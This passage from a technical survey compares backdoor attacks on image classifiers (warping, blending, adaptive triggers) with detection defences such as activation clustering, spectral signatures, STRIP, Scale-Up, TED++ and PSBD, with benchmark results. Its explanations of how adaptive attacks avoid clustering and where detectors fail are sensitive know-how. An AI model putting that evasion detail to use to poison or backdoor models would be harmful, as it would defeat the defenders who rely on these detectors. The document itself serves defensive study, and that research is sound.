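| Dataset | Poisoning rate | WaNet success | BppAttack success | Warp's mean squared pixel change |
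|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 95.3% | 69.5% | 0.00072 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 0.00096 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 87.9% | 4.7% | 0.00220 |
| Imagenette | 0.3% | 61.0% | 1.0% | 0.00049 |

The CIFAR-10 network had nearly seven times the poisoning rate of the CIFAR-100 network, which may explain why warping worked best on CIFAR-10 in the table. Even so, the gain over CIFAR-100 was less than four points. BppAttack did better on CIFAR-100 at the much lower rate, with pixel changes of almost exactly the same size on both datasets.

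CIFAR-100 may therefore make a classifier more sensitive to these two triggers, as the argument about easy cues predicts. The evidence is thin, since each figure comes from one run and WaNet's success varies widely between random seeds. BppAttack's failure on Tiny ImageNet also shows that more classes do not always make a subtle trigger easier to learn.

WaNet succeeded on CIFAR-100, but it reduced benign accuracy by almost seven points, from 73.3% for a clean network to 66.6%. On CIFAR-10 the drop was about one point. An attack that succeeds more easily on a harder dataset may therefore also be easier to notice there.

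The warp's strength also differs between datasets. Its mean squared pixel change is about four and a half times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on Imagenette, while the blend's varies by only a quarter across the four datasets. At 5% poisoning, WaNet's success rate falls in the same order as its pixel change, from 99.93% on Tiny ImageNet to 99.8% on CIFAR-100, 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on Imagenette. These differences are much smaller than the spread between seeds on CIFAR-10, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it is a reason to measure the pixel change before attributing differences in success to the dataset.

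A stronger trigger can offset the effect of a more complex dataset. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% poisoning and 33.1% of the time on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, its success rate was 99.0%, but the largest pixel change in the test images was about three times as great as on the other datasets.

### SVHN and CIFAR-10

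SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes and images 32 pixels wide, so comparing them would test the effect of image content while keeping the number of classes and the resolution the same. SVHN is the easier task, and many of its images show a digit of one fairly even colour against a similarly plain background.

A small warp changes a pixel's brightness by roughly the shift times the local brightness gradient. In the earlier example, a quarter-pixel shift at a sharp edge changed it by 0.15. If a blurred house number differs from its background by only 0.3, spread over three pixels, the gradient is 0.1 per pixel and the same shift changes the brightness by 0.025. The same warping field should therefore make a much weaker trigger on smooth, low-contrast digits.

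A weaker change in the pixels does not necessarily make the network less sensitive, because smooth images also contain less texture to hide the change. In the earlier filter example, halving both the trigger's effect and the natural variation leaves the share of missed images at 16%. The warp's success on SVHN therefore depends on whether its effect or the natural variation shrinks more, and the gradient rule alone is not enough to determine which.

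The digits in SVHN appear in many fonts, so a network has to give the same label to a straight 7 and a slightly curved one. Training on this variety may teach it to ignore small bends like those of a warp, although the poisoned images also train it to detect one particular set of bends.

Blending should behave differently, because its effect does not depend on edges. The attacker adds nearly the same faint picture to an SVHN house number as to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, and a plain background hides less of it, so a network trained on SVHN should learn a blended trigger at least as easily as one trained on CIFAR-10. The neighbouring digits at the edges of many SVHN images might reduce that advantage, since they add clear shapes that vary between images.

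The experiments above provide no controlled test of these predictions, because none of those that compare datasets includes SVHN. The closest evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the warp's mean squared pixel change differs by a third although the images are the same size. If the warp's settings were also the same, this difference shows that image content alone can change a warp's strength, as the gradient rule implies.

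A fair comparison would need equal numbers of poisoned images, because a poisoning rate of 0.3% means about 220 images on SVHN and 150 on CIFAR-10. It would also need the same architecture, several random seeds for WaNet and a range of trigger strengths low enough for some attacks to fail. Plotting success against the measured pixel change, as well as against the warp's setting, would show whether any difference in success comes from the networks' sensitivity or the triggers' strength.

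## Can triggered images be found by their features?

On CIFAR-10, images with a blended or warping trigger form distinct groups in feature space. Tajalli and colleagues could measure those groups because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender doesn't have this information, and has to work out whether any of the feature vectors in a class come from triggered images of other classes.

### Activation clustering

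*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two images the same label because of different features. It classifies a clean picture of a frog as "frog" because of its frog features. A picture of a dog with the trigger gets the same label because of the trigger, but it also activates dog features, so the two images should have different activations.

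The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then analyses each labelled class separately. Independent component analysis, which rewrites data as a combination of statistically independent parts, reduces the activations to a few numbers per image. The k-means algorithm then divides the images into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one and moves each centre to the mean of its images, repeating the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

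K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest way is to compare the clusters' sizes. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, but 500 poisoned images among 5,500 labelled "frog" should produce a small cluster with about 9% of the images. The defender can also compute the silhouette score of the two clusters. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold set between 0.10 and 0.15.

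A slower test is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster, then use the new network to classify the images in that cluster. If it labels 40 of the 500 images "frog" and 400 "dog", the cluster is almost certainly poisoned, and the defender also learns that the source class is "dog".

In experiments with patch triggers on MNIST and American road signs, k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned images in a different cluster from the clean ones.

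### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine one labelled class at a time, but look for the direction in which its features vary most. Let $h_i$ be the features of image $i$ and $\bar h$ the mean over the class. The defender subtracts the mean from every feature vector, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes the matrix's top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction of length 1 along which the centred features have the largest total squared projection. Each image then gets the score

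$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class and deletes 1.5 times that many images from every class, because the target class is unknown. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, the defender deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. If only one class is poisoned, at least 7,000 of the deleted images are clean.

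Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with very small patches (a single pixel, an X or an L). With as few as 250 poisoned images, the network assigned about 90% of stamped test images to the target class. Filtering removed most, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the misclassification rate on stamped images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

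In one experiment, adding images of planes stamped with the trigger to the images labelled "bird" raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. The same method found nothing when applied to the raw pixels, so it depends on the network having amplified the trigger.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), however, describes an attack with a small trigger, a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images, in which the features of poisoned and clean images do not separate well. The amount of amplification may therefore depend on the network and the details of the attack.

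### How ordinary variation hides a trigger

Spectral signatures work only if the trigger causes more variation than anything else in the class. Suppose the attacker has poisoned a share $\varepsilon$ of a class, and the trigger moves the poisoned images a distance $\Delta$ from the clean ones along the backdoor direction. If both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ in that direction, the variance of the whole class is

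$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

The second term is the variance that comes from having two groups with different means.

The method can miss the trigger in a class where 10% of the images are poisoned. For example, the clean images' features could have variance 1 along the backdoor direction and 3 along another direction, which might distinguish close-ups of frogs from distant views. If the trigger shifts the poisoned images' features by 3 along the backdoor direction, the variance there rises only to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 1.81. The top singular vector therefore follows the difference between close-ups and distant views. If the poisoned images vary as much as the clean ones along that direction, deleting the 15% of images with the highest scores removes about 15% of each group, so the class is still 10% poisoned.

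With a shift of 5, the variance along the backdoor direction is 1 + 0.09 × 25 = 3.25. The top singular vector now points along the backdoor direction, and the same deletion removes about 99% of the poisoned images if both groups follow bell curves.

Large variation within a class can therefore hide poisoned images, even when the trigger shifts their features by several standard deviations. A low poisoning rate can also hide them. In this example, for the poisoned images to be detectable, the shift has to exceed 4.7 when 10% of the class is poisoned and 14.2 when 1% is.

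Tran and colleagues prove that their method works whenever $\Delta^2$ is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is now an upper limit on the variance in every direction. Here that requires a shift of at least 13.4. The condition is not necessary, since the method already succeeds at a shift of 5.

Activation clustering has a similar weakness. The k-means algorithm is designed to minimise the average squared distance between images and their cluster centres. If it runs directly on the features, splitting the class into close-ups and distant views reduces this average by about 1.91. Separating the poisoned images reduces it by 0.81 at a shift of 3 and about 2.25 at a shift of 5, so k-means also favours the wrong split at the smaller shift and the right one at the larger shift.

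### SPECTRE and whitening

SPECTRE, a method from 2021, corrects for ordinary variation before searching for the trigger. It uses whitening, which rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the variance along the close-up direction from 3 to 1. The variance along the backdoor direction stays at 1.81, because the clean variance there is already 1. The backdoor direction now has the largest variance even at a shift of 3, and deleting the top 15% removes about 80% of the poisoned images instead of 15%.

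However, the defender has to estimate the clean variation from data that includes poisoned images. An ordinary estimate would give a variance of 1.81 along the backdoor direction, and dividing by that number would reduce the variance to 1, the same as in every other direction. After such whitening, the top direction matches the backdoor direction only by chance. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) contains a proof of this failure.

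SPECTRE uses robust covariance estimation, which limits how much a small group of unusual images can affect the estimate. It then scores images with QUE (quantum entropy), which can account for several high-variance directions instead of only the top one.

The same 2022 paper shows that filtering without whitening can increase the share of poisoned images. If the poisoned images lie close to the class average along the direction with the most variation, the filter deletes only clean images. In a class of 1,000 images with 100 poisoned ones, deleting 150 clean images raises the poisoned share from 10% to 11.8%.

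Robust estimation does not make SPECTRE reliable against every attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE worked well in some cases and failed in others, even though it was given the target class. The attack was on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones.

### Results for blended and warping triggers

None of the triggers in these early experiments covered the whole image. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024) tested activation clustering on blending and WaNet. They also tested SCAn, which uses clean images to estimate how much images normally vary within a class, then checks whether a class is better described as one group or two.

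| Method and trigger | CIFAR-10: caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | GTSRB: caught | GTSRB: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, blend | 100% | 30.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Activation clustering, warp | 99.2% | 32.4% | 0.4% | 25.9% |
| SCAn, blend | 100% | 0% | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| SCAn, warp | 98.6% | 1.1% | 54.1% | 1.9% |

"Caught" is the share of triggered images the method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean images it flagged.

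Activation clustering caught every blended image on CIFAR-10, but also flagged nearly a third of the clean images. On the GTSRB road signs, it caught no blended images. Plots of the last-layer features explain the difference, because the blended images are well separated from the clean ones on CIFAR-10 but overlap with them on GTSRB.

Activation clustering gave almost the same results on warped images. SCAn had far fewer false alarms on CIFAR-10 for both triggers but missed about half of the triggered road signs.

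Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, varied the number of warped images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Activation clustering separated warped and clean images well when poisoned images made up a large share of the target class, but did worse at the lowest share, 9.6% (about 530 images, or roughly 1% of the training set). They also found no single size threshold for activation clustering that worked at every poisoning rate, and a defender does not know the rate beforehand.

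Guo and colleagues' results for SCAn conflict with the table. They found that it performed badly on the warping trigger and considered this unsurprising, because the trigger changes each image differently. Jebreel and colleagues found that it caught nearly every warped image on the same dataset. The two groups used different test procedures, and Guo's group used a VGG19 network, so SCAn's success against warping may depend on the procedure or the network.

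### Separation is not guaranteed

All these methods assume latent separability. Tran and colleagues argued that training should amplify a trigger's effect until poisoned images stand out, because the trigger predicts its label well. They did not prove that this always happens.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it need not. They designed Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch so that the features of poisoned training images mix with those of clean ones, while the backdoor still works at test time. Tajalli and colleagues measured both attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, alongside ordinary blending and BadNets:

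| Attack | Attack success rate | Silhouette score (training images) | Distribution measure (test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 94.8% | 0.276 | 2.08 |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9% | 0.149 | 2.10 |
| BadNets | 100% | 0.355 | 2.54 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 |

A backdoor can work without forming clear groups in the training data. Adap-Blend has little more than half the silhouette score of ordinary blending, but its success rate is only about seven percentage points lower. Adap-Patch leaves almost no visible grouping and still succeeds more than 90% of the time.

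In the last column, which covers test images, Adap-Blend is as distinct as ordinary blending. This is likely because its trigger is stronger at test time, with a mean squared pixel change of 0.0082 compared with 0.0023 in training. Defenders may therefore detect Adap-Blend more easily by checking incoming images than by filtering the training data.

The adaptive attacks are also less reliable on other datasets. At the same poisoning rate, Adap-Blend succeeded about 82% of the time on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but only 54% on Imagenette. Adap-Patch succeeded less than 3% of the time on all three.

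Weaker separation seems to matter in practice. Tajalli and colleagues compared their measurements with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, adjusting for the dataset and how well each attack worked. Evasion of feature-based detectors was most closely associated with small footprints in the features, although no single measure predicted the results of every defence.

### Choosing the critical layer

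Most of these methods use the last layer before classification. Jebreel and colleagues argue that this is often too late, because by then a trigger may have moved an image's features close to those of the target class. A few layers earlier, the features of clean target-class images have begun to resemble one another, but those of triggered images are still different. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer where the two groups differ most the critical layer.

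Their method finds this layer using only clean images and the trained network, without the training data. For each layer in the second half of the network, the defender averages the features of the clean images in a class and computes the cosine similarity between each image's features and that average. The defender then picks the layer where the mean similarity rises most from the layer before. Each image's score is the sum of its similarities in that layer and the two before it.

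The defender computes each new image's score for the class that the network assigns to it, and flags the image if the score is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean. For example, if the mean is 2.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the defender flags any image with a score below 2.45.

For blended triggers, the method detected every triggered image on both datasets, with false alarm rates of 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on GTSRB. For WaNet, it detected 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on GTSRB, with false alarm rates of 1.5% and 6.5%. It performed much better than activation clustering on GTSRB's road signs, where the last-layer features overlapped. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, it detected slightly fewer triggered images than activation clustering but raised far fewer false alarms.

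Jebreel and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the network to keep the features of triggered images close to those of clean images. Detection fell only slightly, and the network's accuracy on clean images dropped so much that a user would probably reject the network.

Guo and colleagues disagree that the choice of layer matters so much. They got similar results from every layer when they reduced the features with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. Jebreel and colleagues saw the overlap on road signs in plots made with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variation. As in the variance example, such a plot can miss a trigger that shifts images in a direction with less variation.

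### Density clustering and centroids

Guo and colleagues propose CCA-UD, a method that avoids activation clustering's assumptions that each class has two clusters and that the smaller one is suspicious. It first uses UMAP to reduce the features of one labelled class to two dimensions. DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, then groups images that lie in the same crowded region. DBSCAN can find any number of clusters, even if they differ greatly in size.

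To check a cluster, the defender returns to the full features and computes

$$\beta = \bar r - \bar h_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the cluster and $\bar h_{\text{clean}}$ is the mean of a few verified clean images of the same class. The defender adds $\beta$ to the features of clean images from other classes and lets the last part of the network classify the results. If enough of them switch to the class under inspection, the cluster is poisoned.

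The vector $\beta$ roughly estimates the trigger's effect on the features without requiring knowledge of the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, it also contains the difference between the source classes and the target class. For triggered images labelled "frog", subtracting the clean frog features makes the output "frog" less likely, so the trigger's own effect must be strong enough to overcome this. A harmless cluster, such as close-ups of frogs, may also differ from the class average, but adding that difference to the features of a lorry image should rarely make the network classify it as a frog. The test can therefore separate ordinary variation from variation that changes the network's output.

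On CIFAR-10 with the warping trigger, CCA-UD had an AUC close to 1 at all five poisoning rates tested. The AUC is the probability that a method gives a random poisoned image a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Across three attacks, including warping, CCA-UD caught 99.6% of poisoned images with 0.2% false alarms.

Guo and colleagues added faint stripes across whole images from 16 classes of road signs, which is the closest they came to testing a blended picture. CCA-UD caught 96.5% of the striped images with 5.8% false alarms. Its AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.897 for activation clustering.

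These results do not extend to the adaptive attacks. In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tested CCA-UD against Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and an attack with a single source class, and it detected none of the poisoned images. The poisoning rate was 0.3%, or about 3% of the target class, whereas the lowest share in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests was 9.6%. CCA-UD looks for poisoned clusters by testing their centroids, so it cannot find poisoned images if they never form their own cluster.

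### Using local details in the images

LFPD, the defence proposed in that paper, tries to restore the missing separation during training. Two dog images with the same cartoon blended into them share some local details regardless of their features, so the defender measures the similarity between images directly from their pixels.

The program finds the ten strongest corners in each image, which are points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction. It compares the small square of pixels around each corner with the squares from another image. A square matches the closest square in the other image if their difference is less than half its difference from the second closest. The more matches two images have, the higher their similarity $s_{ij}$. The program sets $s_{ij}$ to zero unless it exceeds the highest similarity found between clean images of the same two classes, so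 that ordinary resemblances do not count.

During training, the defender adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\beta \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the term (0.5 in the experiments). Minimising the sum pulls the features of similar images together, so images with the same trigger form a group even if the attack would normally scatter them. The defender then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of clean images in each class and flags training images that are very unlikely under it.

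On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, LFPD detected all the Adap-Blend images with no false alarms and all the Adap-Patch images with 0.2% false alarms. Training on local similarities therefore separated triggered images from clean ones, which CCA-UD could not do using the ordinary features.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Guo, Demontis and colleagues chose each method's detection threshold with knowledge of which images were poisoned. They also used only one dataset, enlarged the images to 192 pixels and did not test ordinary blending or WaNet. The method seems poorly suited to warping, which doesn't add the same picture to each image and so leaves no shared corners to match. An attacker could also try blending in a smooth pattern without sharp corners.

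### Following an image through the layers

TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics) checks incoming images using all the network's layers rather than just one. The defender needs a small set of clean, labelled images. At each layer, TED ranks these images by their distance from the incoming image and records the rank of the nearest one in the predicted class.

Suppose the network labels a new image "frog", and a program ranks clean images by their closeness to it at four successive layers. For a clean frog, the nearest clean frog might rank 3, 1, 1 and 1. For a triggered dog, the ranks might be 12, 20, 9 and 1, because the image resembles other dogs until the trigger takes effect. The program flags sequences that differ too much from those of clean images.

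However, the positions don't measure distance. A triggered image can lie far from every clean image and still have a frog as its nearest neighbour. Its position is then 1, which looks normal. This is more likely with few clean images, because the gaps between them are larger.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance limit. It treats the clean features of each class as lying near a smooth surface, surrounded by a tube whose width the program estimates from the distances between neighbouring clean images. A new image that lies outside the tube at some layer gets the worst possible position there, so with 50 clean images, a misleading 1 becomes 50. Principal component analysis then finds the usual patterns in the clean images' sequences of positions, and the program flags a new image if those patterns reproduce its sequence poorly.

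The AUC on CIFAR-10 depends on how many clean images the defender has per class:

| Trigger and method | 20 per class | 10 per class | 5 per class | 2 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, TED | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.368 |
| Blend, TED++ | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.921 | 0.884 |
| Warp, TED | 0.866 | 0.756 | 0.965 | 0.918 |
| Warp, TED++ | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.887 |
| Adap-Blend, TED | 0.760 | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.680 |
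| Adap-Blend, TED++ | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.931 | 0.962 |

The gain is clearest for Adap-Blend, where TED++ does much better at every size. Its scores show that a triggered image can leave a detectable path through the network even when the attack was designed to hide it at the last layer.

Le and colleagues say that TED fails on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images, with an AUC below 0.7, but their detailed results are more mixed. With 50 images (five per class), TED's average AUC over nine attacks is 0.830, compared with 0.967 for TED++. TED's AUC is below 0.7 for Adap-Blend and two other attacks, but it detects ordinary blending and warping better than TED++ does. With two images per class, TED's AUC on blending is 0.368, which is worse than guessing, but it still detects warping slightly better than TED++ does.

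On GTSRB, TED++ detects blended triggers better than TED does, whether there are 20, 10, 5 or 2 clean images per class. For warping, TED is slightly better with 20, 10 or 2 images per class, and the two are practically equal with 5. The distance limit therefore greatly improves detection of Adap-Blend, and of blended triggers when there are very few clean images, but it doesn't consistently help against WaNet.

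## Do triggered images behave differently when they are altered?

Most of the detectors described so far compare features, which requires access to the network's internals. Another group alters the image, or sometimes the network, and checks whether the prediction changes. The network uses many details to classify a clean picture of a frog, so a large enough disturbance usually changes the prediction or at least lowers the network's confidence. A strong trigger determines the prediction almost alone, so the prediction should stay the same as long as the trigger survives the disturbance. Several of these methods need only the network's outputs, so they also work on a classifier that runs on someone else's server.

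### Overlaying other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, disturb an incoming image by overlaying other pictures on it. The program makes up to 100 copies of the image, mixes a different clean picture into each one and runs them all through the network. If $y_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for one copy, the entropy of that prediction is

$$H = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i.$$

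The entropy is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 100%. With two classes, it is 1 when the network gives each class 50%. STRIP averages the entropy over the copies and flags the image if the average is low.

A network that distinguishes only frogs from lorries might give "frog" a probability of 0.5 for a clean frog image under one overlay and 0.8 under another. The entropies of these predictions are 1 and 0.72 bits, averaging 0.86. If the frog image carries a trigger for "lorry", the network might give "lorry" a probability of 0.99 under both overlays, for an average entropy of 0.08 bits.

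The score measures the uncertainty of each prediction, not whether the predicted class changes. A network that gave "frog" a 99% probability under one overlay and "lorry" a 99% probability under the other would also score 0.08. STRIP therefore relies on mixed clean pictures producing uncertain predictions.

The defender sets the threshold by scoring clean images, fitting a bell curve to their scores and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a 1% rate gave a threshold of 0.28. All 2,000 images with a patch trigger scored below it.

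STRIP relies on the trigger working on any picture and surviving the overlay. A patch keeps its position and outline. A blended cartoon also stays in place, but it becomes fainter if the overlay dilutes the original image. Gao and colleagues blended Hello Kitty into CIFAR-10 images at an opacity of 0.3 and separated triggered from clean images without error, but the margin was small. The lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024. For a small patch, those scores were 0.029 and less than 0.00000001. They acknowledge that STRIP is poorly suited to backdoors that work only on certain source classes.

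The network recognises a warp from small shifts in the photograph's own edges, not from added content that could show through a second picture. Overlaying another picture mixes those shifted edges with undistorted ones. Noise mode, which trains the network to ignore disturbed warps, makes the warp even harder to detect this way. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.475 for STRIP on WaNet with CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.510 on CIFAR-10 and 0.424 on GTSRB.

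Pal and colleagues, however, report an AUC of 0.896 for the same combination on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on Tiny ImageNet. The conflict may come from how each group made its warped training images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed in *PSBD* that STRIP and several other detectors did worse against attacks that add correctly labelled images containing the trigger pattern, as noise mode roughly does. Without such images, a network can learn the general softness that warping causes, and an overlay may not remove that softness.

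Sometimes the expected difference is reversed. *MISA* (2021) shows examples of road signs that produced higher entropy than clean images when the trigger was over the main part of the picture. Pal and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.138 for STRIP on Adap-Blend, so STRIP usually rated the triggered images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

### Adding noise

Fu and colleagues' detector flags any unusual response, whether it is too stable or not stable enough. Four of its five measures copy the central region of the incoming image into clean images, or the other way round, and count how often the label changes. These four measures work when some region contains the trigger but not the object, which is impossible when the trigger is a warp that runs through the whole object.

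The fifth measure adds random noise to every pixel and counts how often the prediction stays the same. As the noise increased, predictions on clean road signs changed more often. Predictions on warped signs first became less stable and then more stable. Light noise can evidently stop the warp from working as a trigger while the sign is still readable, so the prediction changes.

The noise measure greatly improves the detection of warped images. Adding it to the other four measures raised the AUC on WaNet from 0.508, about the same as guessing, to 0.924 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.746 to 0.992 on GTSRB. The detector caught 87.1% of warped images on CIFAR-10 with 11.2% false alarms, and 97.7% on GTSRB with 1.2%. Fu and colleagues tested blending only on MNIST, where they caught about 91% of the triggered digits with about 2.5% false alarms.

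The method needs 30 clean images to learn what is normal and, in these tests, another 100 to set the threshold. Rejecting every flagged image on CIFAR-10 cut the WaNet attack's success rate from 99.5% to 12.4%, but also cut accuracy on clean images from 93.9% to 85.1%.

### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo and colleagues' detector, Scale-Up, brightens the image instead. It makes five copies by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at 1 (white). The network then labels each copy. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, so an image scores 0.8 if four of the five do. The defender flags the image if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

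The basic version needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not probabilities or clean images. Brightening changes the predicted labels of clean images more often in some classes than in others, so a second version uses a few clean images per class to correct for this.

Guo and colleagues also prove that images with a patch or blended trigger keep the target label when brightened. The proof applies only to a simplified model, and only as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison a few per cent of the data, so the proof offers little assurance in practice.

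Scale-Up assumes that brightening leaves the trigger recognisable. A white patch stays white and remains visible as long as its surroundings are dark enough. The visibility of a blended trigger depends much more on the photograph. If the blend makes two neighbouring pixels in a grey area 0.42 and 0.50, multiplying by 3 pushes both above 1, so both become white and the pattern disappears. In a dark area, pixels of 0.10 and 0.14 become 0.30 and 0.42, and the pattern gets clearer.

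Pal and colleagues found that a blended trigger almost disappeared from a CIFAR-10 image when its pixel values were multiplied by 7. Scale-Up's AUC on blended triggers was 0.503 on CIFAR-10 and 0.712 on Tiny ImageNet. They also found that the method can mistake clean images for triggered ones, because clean pictures of dark objects kept their shape, and therefore their label, at high factors.

Warping fared better in the same tests, with AUCs of 0.726 and 0.991. Brightening doesn't move any pixels, so the warp's shifted edges remain except where they turn white. An overlay therefore seems to harm a warp more than brightening does.

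### When the test trigger is weaker

Scale-Up and STRIP also depend on the strength of the trigger at test time. Lin and colleagues trained a network on BadNets' square patch at full opacity. When they also tested it at full opacity, the attack succeeded on 99.65% of images, and the AUC was 0.96 for Scale-Up and 0.99 for STRIP. When they lowered only the test opacity to 0.7, the attack still succeeded on 91.62% of images, but the AUC fell to 0.62 for Scale-Up and 0.80 for STRIP.

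STRIP's decline makes sense because an overlay disturbs a patch that is already fainter. Scale-Up's larger decline is harder to explain. If the patch is white, its pixels are at least 0.7 at the lower opacity, and multiplying them by 3 makes them fully white again. The brightened copies should then be the same as those of an image with an opaque patch. The decline may therefore depend on implementation details, such as when the program clips high values.

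The same experiment covers the two whole-image triggers. With a slightly weakened Hello Kitty blend, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time and both detectors had an AUC of 0.84. With a WaNet warp trained at a strength of 2.0 and tested at 1.4, the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time. Scale-Up had an AUC of 0.83 on this warp, while STRIP's was 0.50, again no better than guessing.

### Brightening only the part that matters

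Pal and colleagues adapted Scale-Up to find poisoned images in a training set, for a defender who has no verified clean images and no basis for choosing a threshold. They add a mask $m$, which keeps the pixels that matter for the trigger and suppresses the rest. Before multiplying, the program also subtracts a small constant $\tau$ from every pixel, so that fewer of them turn white:

$$x^m = (x - \tau) \odot m.$$

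The program multiplies $x^m$ by each whole number from 2 to 12, which makes 11 copies. Each copy counts +1 if it keeps the original image's label and −1 if it does not, and the score is the average. If 8 of the 11 copies keep the label, the score is (8 − 3) / 11 = 0.45. The method has a built-in threshold of zero, and any image that scores above it counts as poisoned.

The defender knows neither the mask nor the poisoned images at the start, so the program alternates between estimating each. It searches for a small mask that keeps the predictions stable on the images it currently suspects, then uses that mask to score all the images again. The program uses one mask for the whole dataset, which suits a patch or a cartoon in a fixed position and may also suit WaNet, whose warping field shifts the same places in every image.

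On CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUC of 0.953 for blending and 0.933 for warping, compared with 0.503 and 0.726 for Scale-Up. It caught 99.9% of blended images with a false alarm rate of 10.4%, and 87.9% of warped images with a rate of 11.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 97.9% of blended images and 100% of warped images, with false alarm rates of 0.6% and 0.5%.

High detection rates did not always get rid of the backdoor. Pal and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained the network:

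| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images caught | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blend | 99.9% | 100% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 87.9% | 98.5% | 32.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blend | 97.9% | 99.8% | 32.4% |
| 200-class ImageNet subset, blend | 93.5% | 99.6% | 89.3% |

The attacker had poisoned 10% of each dataset, so missing 6.5% of the poisoned images in the ImageNet subset leaves about 0.65% of the original data poisoned. That is more than the 0.3% that Tajalli and colleagues poisoned in Tiny ImageNet, where a blended trigger worked 84% of the time. The figure for warping is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which suggests that the backdoor survived in one run and largely disappeared in the others. Deleting so many clean images also reduced benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points for both triggers.

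### Switching off parts of the network

PSBD, the method that Li and colleagues propose for cleaning training data, disturbs the network rather than the image. It uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and normally runs only during training. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then switches dropout on while the network makes predictions.

Under heavy dropout, the CIFAR-10 networks usually changed their predictions on clean images, nearly always to the target class, but hardly changed their predictions on triggered images. Li and colleagues explain that dropout removes the details that identify an object such as a frog, but leaves the network's strong association between the trigger and the target class intact.

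The program scores each training image using the class that the network predicts without dropout. The score is the probability of that class without dropout minus its average probability over three runs with dropout. A low score suggests that the image may contain a trigger. Suppose a clean image of a frog has a probability of 0.98 without dropout and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 with it. The average with dropout is 0.20, so the score is 0.78. A triggered image that goes from 0.99 to an average of 0.98 scores only 0.01.

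The defender needs some extra clean images, which can be unlabeled. The dropout rate should be high enough to change about 80% of predictions on these images. Among such rates, the program picks the one at which the full training set differs most from the clean images, because dropout changes fewer predictions on any poisoned images in the training set. The program then flags every training image whose score is below the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores.

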